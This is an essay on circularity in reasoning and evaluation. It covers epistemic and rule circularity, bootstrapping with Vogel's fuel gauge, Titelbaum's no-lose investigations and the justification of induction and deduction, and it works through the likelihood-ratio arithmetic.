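# Circularity in self-referential reasoning and evaluation: when conclusions are built into premises

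## What it means for a conclusion to be built into its premises

Circularity is a defect in which the result of an argument, test or measurement depends on what it is supposed to establish. Philosophers have mostly studied it in arguments, but it also occurs in school examinations, instruments and computer models that other models grade. A standard illustration comes from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid (1710–1796), who remarked in his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* that trying to prove by reasoning that our reason is trustworthy is absurd in the same way as trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

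Reid left it to the reader to see what is wrong with asking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* spells it out: honest or not, the man will say that he is. An honest man says so because it is true, and a liar says so because he lies. The questioner could have written down the answer before he opened his mouth, and he knows no more after hearing it than he did before. (A man who lies only now and then might own up to it, so the question is not worthless in every conceivable case. But he is hardly the man whom anyone is worried about.)

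Reid was criticizing Descartes, who had raised the doubt that some malignant being might have given him faculties that mislead him. Descartes tried to remove the doubt by proving that a non-deceiving God exists. But he had to rely on those same faculties to follow the proof, and if they are faulty, they may have failed him there too. Reid thought that even a mathematical demonstration would not help, since judging one takes the same faculties. He still held that our faculties are trustworthy, and counted this among the first principles, which people rightly believe without proof. A circular argument can have a true conclusion, just as a man can be honest even though his own word is useless as evidence of it.

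### Five forms

In premise circularity, the conclusion, perhaps reworded, is itself one of the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* takes an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, in which a speaker argues that unlimited freedom of speech benefits the state because it serves the interest of the community that everyone may say what he likes. The change of wording obscures that he has made the same claim twice. Sometimes the circle is longer, as when a believer trusts the Bible because it is the word of God and believes in God on the evidence of the Bible. The conclusion can also be built into a single word, as in "capital punishment is murder, so it is wrong," which assumes the answer if the dispute was about whether capital punishment is murder.

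An argument is epistemically circular when it concludes that a source is reliable from premises that a person accepts only by trusting that source. A man might test his watch by looking at it, seeing that it shows noon, concluding that it is noon, and recording one correct reading. His premises are just a list of times and readings, and none of them states that the watch is reliable. For this reason, the philosopher William Alston (1985), in *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles*, distinguished epistemic circularity from logical circularity. The arguer presupposes that the source is reliable when he claims to know his premises. The fault therefore lies in how he came by them, and reading the argument does not always reveal it. If the man had taken the true time from a station clock, the same list would make a reasonable case that the watch is reliable.

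An argument is rule-circular when it defends a rule of inference by using that rule. Suppose an uncle says, "We should do as the family has always done, because that is how the family has always decided things." His premise may well be true, and a stranger could check it in old letters. The argument is circular because only someone who already accepts tradition as a guide will take the step from "always have" to "should".

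Definitional circularity occurs when a quantity is defined by the measure meant to assess it, so nobody can show that the measure is wrong. For example, a school might define a "good reader" as a pupil who scores above 80 on its reading test. If the school then announces that the test identified every good reader, it is only repeating its definition.

In feedback circularity, using a measure changes the thing it is meant to measure until the two agree, so their agreement no longer shows that the measure was right. Suppose a school puts the top scorers on a September reading test in a class with the best teacher and the most books, and finds in June that these pupils read best. The finding is true, and reading ability is real and distinct from the test score. But the pupils read best in June because of the teaching they were given on the basis of their September scores.

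### Where the fault lies

"A, therefore A" is a valid argument, so it is a mistake to call it bad logic. An argument is valid when its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and no sentence can be true and false at once. Aristotle excluded such arguments because he required a deduction to reach something other than its premises. Modern logic drops that requirement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats begging the question as an epistemic fallacy, a fault in how an argument supports belief. Longer circular arguments can contain an invalid step, but as Abram Demski points out in *Circular Reasoning*, an essay defending the practice, that step would be a problem even without the circle.

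A circular argument cannot persuade someone who doubts its conclusion, because they will also doubt the premise that restates the conclusion or depends on it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology*, an argument can resolve doubt if it can justify its conclusion even for someone who began by disbelieving it or suspending judgment. Failing to persuade is a fault in a debate, but a good deal of reasoning happens outside debates. The man with the watch is not arguing with anybody, and he has still learned nothing about his watch.

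So something else seems to be wrong, and epistemologists often describe it as a failure of transmission. An argument transmits justification when its conclusion is justified because its premises are. Everyone agrees that premise circularity prevents this, but epistemic circularity is contested. Bondy argues in *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure* that it prevents transmission too. Alston wrote in 1985 that it seemed to spoil an argument as surely as logical circularity does, but he later came to think that if a source is in fact reliable, a person can use its track record to form a justified belief that it is reliable.

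Even the more lenient Alston objected that checking a source against itself does not help people tell trustworthy sources from the rest, which is their purpose in asking whether a source is reliable. A crystal-ball gazer who checks the ball against the ball will compile as good a record as anyone. This objection holds whatever one thinks about justification. It is the most useful one for practical purposes, and it can also be quantified.

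### Likelihood ratios

The prior is the probability that someone gives to a claim before a result comes in, and the posterior is the probability that he should give it afterwards. What carries him from one to the other is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The arithmetic is simplest in odds:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

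Suppose a market has 100 grain dealers, of whom 50 are honest. A buyer who picks a dealer at random has a prior of 50% that the dealer is honest, or odds of 1 to 1. As in Reid's example, he asks the dealer whether he is honest, and the dealer says yes. Honest and dishonest dealers all say yes, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The odds stay at 1 to 1 because the answer is no evidence of honesty.

Now suppose the buyer weighs one of the dealer's sacks on the public scales instead. Suppose also that honest dealers are occasionally careless and fill only 90% of their sacks to the full weight, while dishonest dealers don't cheat every time and fill 30%. A full sack then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.3, which is 3, so the odds that the dealer is honest rise to 3 to 1, a posterior of 75%. Counting sacks gives the same result. If the buyer weighed one sack from every dealer, he could expect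 45 full sacks from honest dealers and 15 from dishonest ones, and 45 out of 60 is 75%. A short sack would have lowered his posterior to 12.5%, since he could expect 5 short sacks from honest dealers and 35 from dishonest ones.

The buyer has a 60% chance of ending up 75% confident and a 40% chance of ending up 12.5% confident, so on average his confidence stays at the 50% he started with. This holds for evidence in general and is usually called conservation of expected evidence, the name Demski uses. So if no possible result of a check would lower the buyer's confidence, as when a dealer offers a test he cannot fail, no result should raise it either.

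This gives a test for all five forms, which is whether an unfavourable result is more probable when the claim is false than when it is true. A procedure that can come out either way may still fail this test. If a buyer tosses a coin to decide whether a dealer is honest, tails is as likely for a dishonest dealer as for an honest one, so the likelihood ratio is still 1.

A circle can also mislead by causing someone to count one piece of evidence twice. Demski borrows an illustration from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which people count themselves by passing along a sheet of paper to which each adds 1. This works until the sheet comes back to somebody who has already added his. In the market, the buyer weighs one full sack and tells his partner that the dealer is probably honest. The partner tells the miller, and a week later the miller tells the buyer. If the buyer treats this as new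 evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, his odds rise from 3:1 to 9:1. The sack is real evidence, but he has counted it twice and is now 90% sure.

Circular support can still have a ratio slightly above 1. The buyer could ask the dealer twenty questions about where he bought his grain and at what price, and see whether the answers fit together. He would still be relying on the dealer's word alone, but liars sometimes contradict themselves, so an honest man is a little more likely than a liar to give a consistent story. Alston makes a similar observation about our faculties. We might have remembered discovering things that imply that memory is unreliable, or the science of perception might have found that what we believe we see has no regular connection with what is there, but neither has happened. He thinks this avoids one possible argument against reliability but is not an adequate argument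 for it. Demski goes a bit further and counts a consistent circle as slight positive evidence, provided one thought beforehand that a contradiction might turn up.

How strongly a consistent story supports a man's honesty depends on how often a false one would have contradicted itself under the same questions, and a practised swindler's story hardly ever does. A circle of two steps, such as the one about God and the Bible, also has few places where a contradiction could have appeared. A man who survives a long, unrehearsed cross-examination has given some evidence of his honesty, even though he is the only witness to it, but a bare "yes" gives none.

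### Goodhart's law is a different problem

Goodhart's law resembles circularity, and people easily confuse the two. The law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was chosen to track once people make it a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law and describes the general case with two functions. For each state $s$ of the world, $G(s)$ is how well that state meets the regulator's true goal, and $M(s)$ is its value on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The regulator cannot act on $G$ directly, so he selects states in which $M$ is high. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimization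 makes the statistical relationship between $M$ and $G$ collapse.

If the school's head teacher rewards staff for high scores on the reading test, they will drill their pupils in its question types, and scores will rise while reading ability stays the same. The claim that scores track reading is then false, but it isn't circular. Reading ability exists apart from the score, so a visitor can discover the gap by handing a child an unfamiliar book.

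Definitional circularity rules out that discovery. If "reading ability" just means the score, then $G$ and $M$ are the same function, and the difference between them is zero in every state of the world. Drilling that raises the score now improves reading by definition. The visitor can still report that the children stumble over an unfamiliar book, but the school can answer that this is not what it means by reading. He would have to dispute the definition and explain why a score on this test should not be called reading ability.

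In feedback circularity, there is a gap between $G$ and $M$ at first, but it closes because $G$ moves. When the school gives its best teaching to September's top scorers, the visitor who arrives in June with his unfamiliar book will correctly find that the high scorers read better, but his check comes too late to settle whether the test was any good in September. If the teaching makes enough difference, almost any children placed in the top class would be ahead by June, even if the school had picked them by lot. Better evidence would be independent reading records from before the school sorted anyone, or results from a group of pupils it had placed without looking at their scores.

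## Asking a source whether it is reliable

The grain buyer could check the dealer's word independently by weighing a sack on the public scales. There is no independent check on sense perception as a whole, because anyone who wonders whether the human senses usually get things right has to look, listen or touch to find out. In his 1986 paper *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston argued that, with qualifications, an argument for trusting the senses can be good even when the senses supply its premises.

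### The track-record argument

The simplest argument of this kind counts successes. Alston gives it one line for each belief in a large, carefully chosen sample. With some details filled in, it runs:

1. At noon Ann believed, from looking, that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and there was a goldfinch there.
2. At one o'clock Ben believed, from looking, that there was a tree in front of him, and there was a tree there.
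3. (Many more lines follow. Alston supposes that 97% of the beliefs turn out true.)
4. Therefore, sense experience is a reliable source of belief.

He calls the senses reliable if they would give mostly true beliefs in the situations people normally find themselves in. A good record is therefore only evidence of reliability.

As with the man who checked his watch, the conclusion is not among the premises, and the circularity comes from the second half of each line. Somebody had to establish that there really was a goldfinch, and the obvious way is to look. Alston considers several ways to avoid this. A camera could record what is at the window, but someone must look at the photographs, and if a second instrument analyzes the photographs, someone must read that instrument. Even if ecology were so advanced that we could deduce the goldfinch's presence, as astronomers deduced Neptune's existence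 before anyone had seen it, the deduction would rest on observations. Arguing that the senses must be reliable because they let us predict things doesn't help either, since we find out whether a prediction came true by looking. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise cogent argument for its reliability takes premises from that same source. He thinks the familiar arguments make perception look basic, but he doesn't claim to have proved that it is.

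So a person who uses the argument relies on his senses in practice, without stating anything about them. Alston's defence depends on whether he must also be *justified* in relying on them. If he had to be justified in believing the conclusion before he could be justified in believing the premises, he would already need the justification that the argument is meant to provide. Alston thinks perceptual beliefs require less. He proposes that someone who believes there is a tree because there appears to be one, and who has no good reason to think otherwise, is justified, even if he has never considered whether eyesight is reliable. On this principle, he can be justified in believing the premises before he has any justification for the conclusion, which he can then reach by ordinary induction.

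An opponent may say that the appearance of a tree isn't enough, and that the person must also have a justified belief that such appearances are generally right. Alston replies that the appearance and this belief together would then need a further justified belief that the combination is reliable, and so on without end. If the demand has to stop somewhere, he sees no reason not to stop it at the outset. This seems a good answer to someone who makes the demand of every source, but it doesn't answer someone who exempts eyesight while making the demand of fuel gauges and strangers, which is a defensible position.

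Like other circular arguments, this one cannot persuade someone who actually doubts its conclusion. But Alston thinks it can help someone who has always relied on his eyes, without considering whether they are reliable, form an explicit and justified belief that they are.

The crystal-ball gazer is the harder problem. In a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston complained that the argument offers "a stone instead of bread". Its premises are justified only if the senses are in fact reliable, so we can safely say only that if the senses are reliable, their record can show it. The gazer can say the same of his ball, and no record of this kind can remove that condition. Alston elsewhere concluded that we cannot satisfactorily show that any of our basic sources is reliable.

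The encyclopedia calls this puzzling, because he had already granted unconditionally that the argument can show perception to be reliable. It suggests that he was using "show" in two senses. A person shows something in the epistemic sense if they have a good argument with justified premises, and in the dialectical sense if they can convince their audience. On that reading, the track-record argument may succeed epistemically and fail only dialectically. But in one well-known case, nobody needs persuading and the reasoning still looks worthless.

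### Roxanne's fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described the case in 2000. Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked whether the gauge is reliable and has no evidence either way. She reasons as follows.

1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "F".
2. Since it reads "F", she believes that the tank is full.
3. She puts the two beliefs together and deduces that on this occasion the reading matched the tank.
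4. She does this on many other days. The readings vary, but every one of them goes down in her record as a match.
5. She infers by induction that the gauge always matches the tank, and so that it is reliable.

Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, which in its simplest form holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so her belief about the needle is justified, and the gauge is reliable, so her belief about the tank is too. She then reasons from these beliefs by deduction and induction, which are legitimate methods. The theory therefore implies that she is justified in believing that her gauge is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank. Vogel called her procedure bootstrapping and took it to refute the theory.

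The obvious reliabilist replies don't solve the problem. Most reliabilists add that a belief is justified only if the person has no "defeaters", meaning evidence that undermines it. But Roxanne has none, as Titelbaum points out in *Tell Me You Love Me*. She is merely ignorant about the gauge, and counting ignorance as a defeater would go against the spirit of reliabilism. Reliabilists might instead blame the induction in step 5, but Titelbaum gives a version without induction. Suppose Roxanne knows from the start that her gauge is either reliable or "anti-reliable", meaning that it never matches the tank. She can then stop after step 3 on the first day, because one match rules out an anti-reliable gauge and lets her deduce that hers is reliable from a single glance at the dashboard.

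The likelihood ratio shows how little she has learned. Say that the gauge has a prior of 0.5 of being reliable. Roxanne works out what is in the tank by reading the gauge, and then compares the gauge with the answer. She will record a match if the gauge is reliable, and she will record a match if it is not:

$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{reliable})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{unreliable})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

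Her posterior should stay at 0.5 after one match or a thousand.

Now suppose she opens the filler cap and checks the gauge against an accurate dipstick. Suppose also that a reliable gauge agrees with the dipstick 98% of the time. An unreliable gauge shows one of five readings at random (empty, a quarter, a half, three quarters or full), so it agrees 20% of the time. One agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.20, or 4.9, and three have a ratio of 4.9³, or about 118. From even odds, three agreements raise the probability that the gauge is reliable to 118/119, or about 0.99.

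| Result | Posterior if the gauge certifies the match | Posterior if the dipstick does |
|---|---|---|
| One match | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Two matches | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Three matches | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| One mismatch | cannot occur | 0.02 |

She may multiply the ratios only if the matches are independent of one another given the state of the gauge. If an unreliable gauge has stuck at "F" and the tank stays full all week, she learns little more from three matches than from one. The dipstick also must not share the gauge's faults. But the last row already shows the main difference, which is that the dipstick check could have produced evidence against the gauge's reliability.

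### Easy knowledge

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this problem affects almost every theory of knowledge, not only reliabilism. Under a principle he called KR, a source can give a person knowledge only if that person knows that the source is reliable. Anyone who rejects KR accepts what Cohen called basic knowledge (a different use of "basic" from Alston's), which comes from a source that the knower does not yet know to be reliable. Such knowledge is all that Roxanne's reasoning requires.

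Evidentialism makes knowledge depend on a person's evidence. If a wall's looking red is enough for a man to know that it is red, even when he doesn't know that such looks are a good guide to colour, he can note that the wall looked red and was red. By doing the same with other walls, he can build up a perfect record for his colour vision. He has then acquired knowledge about his eyes without properly checking them. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge.

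Cohen made his case by building a bootstrapping example for each of a number of theories. Titelbaum objects that this leaves open whether a theory that accepts KR might have the same problem, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that does. On a coherentist view, a person's beliefs all become knowledge together, once the whole set is coherent enough. Roxanne's beliefs about the tank and her belief about the gauge would then become knowledge at the same moment. This satisfies KR, since she never knows what is in the tank without also knowing that the gauge is reliable. But her reasoning is the same as before and just as easy. To exclude it, KR would have to require that she first know the gauge is reliable, independently of anything she learns from it.

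If that stronger requirement applies to every source, no source can be the first one that a person is entitled to trust, which is the ancient problem of the criterion. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, objects that those who deny basic knowledge over-intellectualize knowledge. The objection is understandable, since a small child knows that there is milk in her cup without having any opinions about the reliability of vision. James Van Cleve went further and argued that a theory immune to bootstrapping will be vulnerable to scepticism, and he preferred to accept bootstrapping. If the choice is between scepticism and bootstrapping, it matters a good deal what exactly is wrong with letting Roxanne draw her conclusion.

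### Investigations that cannot lose

Titelbaum's answer is that her investigation, like the grain dealer's test that he cannot fail, could only have gone one way. He turns this old objection into a definition. Let $p$ be the claim under investigation, $t_1$ a time before the investigation and $t_2$ a particular time after it. Write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for what the investigator has justification to believe at those times, and $K_1$ for what she knows at $t_1$. The investigation is a no-lose investigation if all three of these hold:

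1. She does not yet have justification for $p$: $\neg J_1 p$.
2. She knows in advance that she will not end up with justification for its negation: $K_1(\neg J_2 \neg p)$.
3. She knows in advance that if $p$ is true, she will end up with justification for it: $K_1(p \rightarrow J_2 p)$.

Her advance knowledge is essential. A man who drills directly above an oil field is bound to strike oil, but he doesn't know that beforehand, and there is nothing wrong with his drilling. The fixed date matters as well. Someone who checks the whole numbers one at a time for a certain property may find a number that has it, but he can never establish that none does. The definition rightly excludes his search, despite its resemblance to a no-lose investigation, because there is no particular day by which he knows he will have found such a number. Titelbaum also sets aside cases in which the investigator will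 lose some of her evidence during the investigation, for instance by forgetting it.

Roxanne meets the definition if the theory that permits her reasoning is true and she knows that it is. She starts with no justification for believing the gauge is reliable. She knows that she will record a match whatever the needle shows, and she knows from the theory that if the gauge is reliable, she will end up justified in believing that it is. Titelbaum adds that her brother drives the car or partly fills it every day before she looks, so that she can't tell from the pattern of readings whether the gauge is reliable.

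In Titelbaum's other example, the King of England has heard a rumour, from a source he knows to be unreliable, that the visiting jester Giacomo is a ladies' man. He orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests, which must be true if the rumour is true and convincingly made up if it is false. The penalty for disobedience is death, and Italian noblemen nearby know the facts and would gladly expose him. Giacomo is in fact a ladies' man, and he spends the evening telling true tales. If a theory implies that Giacomo's true testimony justifies the King in believing each tale, it must also imply that the King is now justified in believing the rumour. Titelbaum finds this absurd, because the King simply ordered evidence in the rumour's favour and received it.

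In the terms used for the gauge, the King's command makes the likelihood ratio 1. Titelbaum instead states his conditions in terms of justification, so he can ask which theories of justification can rule out such investigations, and he finds four kinds that can.

A sceptic who thinks nobody is ever justified in believing anything can deny that Roxanne's readings of her fuel gauge justify her in believing it is accurate. So can a theory that rejects closure, the principle that a person is justified in believing whatever follows from her justified beliefs. One might hold, for instance, that justification is always relative to a set of relevant alternatives. When Roxanne asks how much fuel she has, the alternatives are a full tank with the needle at "F", a half-full tank with the needle at the half, and so on, and her reading rules out all but one. When she asks whether the gauge is accurate,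 cases where the needle doesn't match the fuel level become relevant too, and she has done nothing to rule those out. *A Relevant Alternatives Solution to the Bootstrapping and Self-Knowledge Problems* (Bradley, 2014) defends a solution of this general type.

Crispin Wright keeps closure and holds that people are entitled to trust certain fundamental sources, such as perception, without evidence. On this view, an inquiry into perception can never be a no-lose investigation, because everyone starts it with warrant for the conclusion. Fuel gauges are not among these sources, so Roxanne would need independent evidence before she could use hers.

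The last kind of theory accepts Negative Self-Intimation, the principle that whoever lacks justification for a claim is justified in believing that she lacks it. Titelbaum proves that this principle, given closure and one further assumption, rules out no-lose investigations. Suppose that Roxanne finishes her investigation without justification for believing that the gauge is reliable. By the principle, she is justified in believing that she lacks it. But she also knows that if the gauge were reliable, she would have justification by now. So she can conclude that the gauge isn't reliable, which contradicts her advance knowledge that nothing would count against it. Whatever happens, then, she must end up with justification for trusting the gauge, and she could have worked this out on the first morning. The further assumption is that if she already has justification for thinking that she will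 have justification for a claim, she has justification for that claim now. So she had justification for trusting the gauge from the start, which means the investigation was never a no-lose one.

A reliabilist who keeps closure has none of these ways out. Titelbaum concludes that a non-sceptic must give up either closure or externalism, the view that a belief may be justified by a fact the believer cannot detect. He proves that each of the four moves is sufficient but, as he acknowledges, only sketches the case that one of them is necessary.

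### Which step is wrong?

A ban on no-lose investigations identifies which theories to distrust, but not which step in Roxanne's reasoning is at fault. Jonathan Weisberg proposed in 2010 that the fault lies in how the steps are combined. Roughly, under his No Feedback principle, if the readings alone don't make it probable that the gauge is reliable, Roxanne cannot make it probable by first inferring from them what was in the tank and then arguing from that. The principle lets her keep believing the gauge about the fuel, and most naturally blocks the final inductive step.

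Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, thinks that this places the mistake too late. Suppose that Roxanne is justified in believing that the gauge was right on ten days out of ten. A gauge that picked at random from five possible readings would achieve this about once in ten million tries, so it is hard to see how she could accept the record and reasonably stay undecided about the gauge. The same problem arises one step earlier. If she is justified in believing that the needle is at "F" and that the tank is full, she can hardly remain neutral on whether the two match. Barnett therefore places the mistake on the first day, when Roxanne believed an unverified gauge about the fuel.

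He calls his view reductionist because it reduces circularity to a more ordinary fault, trusting a source without prior justification for thinking it reliable. On this view, Roxanne's reasoning would have been bad even if she had stopped at "the tank is full."

To see whether this covers every case, Barnett separates bootstrapping from a more direct procedure that he calls self-verification. In his example, Raymond visits an island of knights, who always answer correctly, knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", hears "yes" and believes it. The stranger reports on his own reliability, whereas Roxanne's gauge reports only on fuel and she draws the conclusion about its reliability herself. Barnett argues that they make the same mistake, since Raymond was not justified in believing the stranger about anything.

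A visitor who merely becomes a little more confident does not quite believe anything, so Barnett needs a version of the rule that works in degrees. He says that one's confidence in an answer should equal the source's expected reliability, an average over the possibilities weighted by how probable each one is:

$$ER = \sum_n P(\text{the source is } n\% \text{ reliable}) \times n\%$$

This holds when there is no other reason to favour one answer over the other. If a stranger is equally likely to be a knight or a fool, his expected reliability is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50%, or 75%, and a visitor who hears him forecast rain should be 75% confident of rain. If he is equally likely to be a knight or a knave, his expected reliability is 50%, and the visitor's confidence in rain should stay at 50%. Suppose the visitor becomes 60% confident of rain anyway. Because the stranger predicted rain, he is a knight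 exactly if it rains, so the visitor must also be 60% confident that he is a knight. The visitor has bootstrapped without forming an outright belief. Trusting the stranger beyond his expected reliability always has this effect.

Barnett then tests whether a source is less reliable about itself than about other things. Carol meets two islanders, A and B, each equally likely to be a knight or a fool. If A says that B is a knight, she should be 75% confident that he is. If A says that he himself is a knight, she should be only 67% confident, since a knight is certain to say so and a fool says so half the time. Self-appraisal therefore looks less reliable here, but Barnett attributes the difference to the kinds of mistake a fool can make. A fool can be wrong about somebody else by calling a fool a knight or a knight a fool, but he can be wrong about himself only in the flattering direction, by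 calling himself a knight.

The effect can also go the other way. If only one islander in five is a knight, A's claim to be a knight raises Carol's confidence that he is one from 20% to 33%, while his claim that B is a knight raises her confidence in B only from 20% to 27%. This supports Barnett's claim that the effect is an ordinary sampling bias that varies with the population, not a special defect of circular reasoning.

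Barnett's account could help Alston. If Roxanne and Raymond went wrong only by trusting an outside source too early, and if people may trust their own eyes and memory without first verifying them, there is no further objection to checking those faculties by using them. Barnett finds this promising, but it depends on the premise that one's own faculties deserve different treatment from a gauge, which he only sketches here and argues for elsewhere.

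### Can a source incriminate itself?

Carol's example showed that asking a source about itself is sometimes informative. Her confidence went up because a fool might have answered "no", and she would then have known that he was not a knight. Keith DeRose used the possibility of a negative answer to defend Descartes in 1992. He argued that using a faculty could lead us to discover that it is unreliable, so if using it leads us to conclude that it is reliable instead, we have some evidence for its reliability.

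A source can also give itself away without being asked. Suppose that Roxanne leaves the car parked overnight and reads the gauge twice. Using the figures from before, a reliable gauge gives the same reading both times in about 96% of cases and a random one in 20%. Agreement between the readings has a likelihood ratio of about 4.8 and raises her from 0.5 to 0.83, nearly as much as the first dip. But a needle that has stuck gives the same reading every time. If that was the fault she was worried about, the ratio is 0.96, and she has learned practically nothing. (Even this test depends on something that the gauge didn't tell her, which is that parked cars do not normally gain or lose fuel.)

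The same division appears with the senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Alvin Goldman that if vision were randomly unreliable, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs, and we would notice. The encyclopedia objects that vision might instead be systematically unreliable, in which case we would keep trusting it.

Descartes' malignant being would cause systematic error of this kind. Barnett calculates how much self-verification helps against it. Suppose a source is equally likely to be 100%, 50% or 0% reliable, and a questioner asks it whether it is 100% reliable. A 100% reliable source answers "yes". So does a 0% reliable one, because the correct answer is "no" and it is always wrong. The 50% reliable source answers "yes" half the time. After a "yes", the three probabilities change from a third each to 40%, 20% and 40%. The questioner can now be fairly sure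 that the source isn't guessing, but he doesn't know whether to believe what it tells him or the opposite, and its expected reliability is still 50%.

The answer is more useful if he already has some reason to think that knaves are rare. Suppose he puts the chances at 45% for a knight, 45% for a fool and 10% for a knave. A "yes" then raises the probability of a knight to 58% by making a fool less likely. It also raises the probability of a knave slightly, to 13%, so he has to learn how rare knaves are from someone else.

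## Justifying a rule of inference by using it

Alston's argument for the senses and Roxanne's argument for her gauge both end by generalizing from a sample. That step is an induction, and neither Alston nor Roxanne defends it. In 1739, David Hume asked how anyone could. Someone who expects bread to nourish him tomorrow because it always has assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents the difficulty of justifying this assumption as a dilemma. Deduction cannot establish it, because deduction proves only necessary truths and nature could have been different. The other option is to argue that the assumption has worked so far, but this also moves from observed cases to unobserved ones, which is the step that needs justifying.

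Suppose every black ball drawn from an urn so far has tasted of liquorice. Wesley Salmon asked what entitles us to conclude that the remaining black balls will taste of liquorice rather than quinine. Someone who answers that such conclusions have usually turned out right is describing only other cases, whose outcomes are already known.

### Induction in defence of induction

Some philosophers have still thought the argument from past success respectable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* quotes a version that Max Black published in 1958. His rule of induction lets us infer "probably, the next A will be B" from "most As examined in a wide variety of conditions have been B". Black argues that most uses of this rule examined in a wide variety of conditions have led from true premises to true conclusions, so the next use probably will too.

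The premise states only that the rule has worked in the past, not that it will go on working. Richard Braithwaite drew this distinction in 1953, between premise circularity and rule circularity. James Van Cleve later defended the inductive argument for induction on reliabilist grounds, much as Alston defended the track-record argument for the senses. But Richard Fumerton, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on epistemic circularity, calls the use of induction to justify induction "pathetic" and thinks that any theory permitting it must be false.

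Black's record, unlike Roxanne's, could at least have included failures. She was bound to write down a match, whereas a person who predicts that bread will nourish him can eat it and find out he was wrong. The weakness is in how Black uses the record, as Salmon showed by imagining a counter-inductivist, who expects past patterns to reverse. Suppose two people have each made 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about the same events, one by induction and the other by counter-induction, so that whenever one was right the other was wrong.

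| | Induction | Counter-induction |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Most observed As have been B, so the next A will probably be B. | Most observed As have been B, so the next A will probably not be B. |
| Record | 900 of 1,000 inductive predictions succeeded. | 900 of 1,000 counter-inductive predictions failed. |
| Conclusion, by the rule itself | The next inductive prediction will probably succeed. | The next counter-inductive prediction will probably not fail. |

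Both arguments have true premises, and each follows its own rule correctly. Suppose instead that the world had been perverse and 900 of the inductive predictions had failed. The inductivist would have to conclude, by his own rule, that his next prediction will fail too. The counter-inductivist would have had 900 successes, so by his own rule he would also have to expect a failure. Because both rules pass their own test in an orderly world and fail it in a perverse one, the test cannot help anyone choose between them.

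The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people may rely on the rules they already use until they find a specific reason to doubt them. Counter-induction has usually led to false conclusions, which is such a reason, and there is no similar reason to doubt induction. This seems right as advice to people who already reason inductively. But a counter-inductivist regards a long run of failures as a good sign, so he will not agree that the failures are a reason to doubt his rule.

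P. F. Strawson argued in 1952 that it makes no sense to ask whether induction is rational, because being rational about matters of fact means proportioning one's beliefs to the evidence as induction requires. He granted that whether induction will continue to succeed is a separate, factual question, and that only inductive evidence could support an answer. A counter-inductivist could therefore accept Strawson's account of the word "rational", stop applying it to his own predictions, and still make all of them.

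### Achilles, the Tortoise and modus morons

It would be natural to conclude that induction is simply less secure than deduction. But deduction has a version of the same problem, and Lewis Carroll's dialogue of 1895 shows where it starts. The Tortoise in Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* accepts two claims:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

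The Tortoise will not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise grants that too. Some months later they have reached a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise estimates that several million remain.

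Achilles' mistake is to keep adding premises when the Tortoise is unwilling to draw a conclusion from them. Following a rule is different from believing that it is a good one, and a person can hold any number of such beliefs without inferring anything. The regress also counts against the demand that a person justify a rule before using it, because the justification would be another argument, and he would need a rule to draw its conclusion.

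Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argued that attempts to justify deduction face problems analogous to those of justifying induction. Her main example is modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". The usual justification relies on the truth table for "if", on which a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Suppose that "A" and "if A then B" are both true. By the truth table, if they are both true, then "B" is true. So "B" is true. This last step itself uses modus ponens.

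Haack then set beside it a rule that she named modus morons, which goes from "B" and "if A then B" to "A". For example, if it has rained, the grass is wet; the grass is wet; so it has rained. (Somebody may have left the sprinkler on.) Its defence can run like this:

1. Suppose that "B" and "if A then B" are both true.
2. Since "B" is true, the following conditional is true as well: if "if A then B" is true, then "B" is true. Call this conditional D.
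3. By the truth table, if "A" is true, then D.
4. From D and "if 'A' is true, then D", it follows by modus morons that "A" is true.

Lines 2 and 3 are correct. Only line 4 is wrong, because it uses modus morons. The defence of modus ponens used modus ponens in the same way.

There are other ways to tell the rules apart. If A is false and B is true, both premises of modus morons are true and its conclusion is false. The rule also causes trouble for anyone who accepts its defence, because line 2 relies on the principle that a conditional is true whenever its second part is. With that principle, they can go from "the grass is wet" to "if the moon is made of cheese, the grass is wet", and then use modus morons to infer that the moon is made of cheese. They can prove anything this way, including that modus morons is invalid. But they have to look beyond the original defence to discover this, since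 no problem arises within the defence itself.

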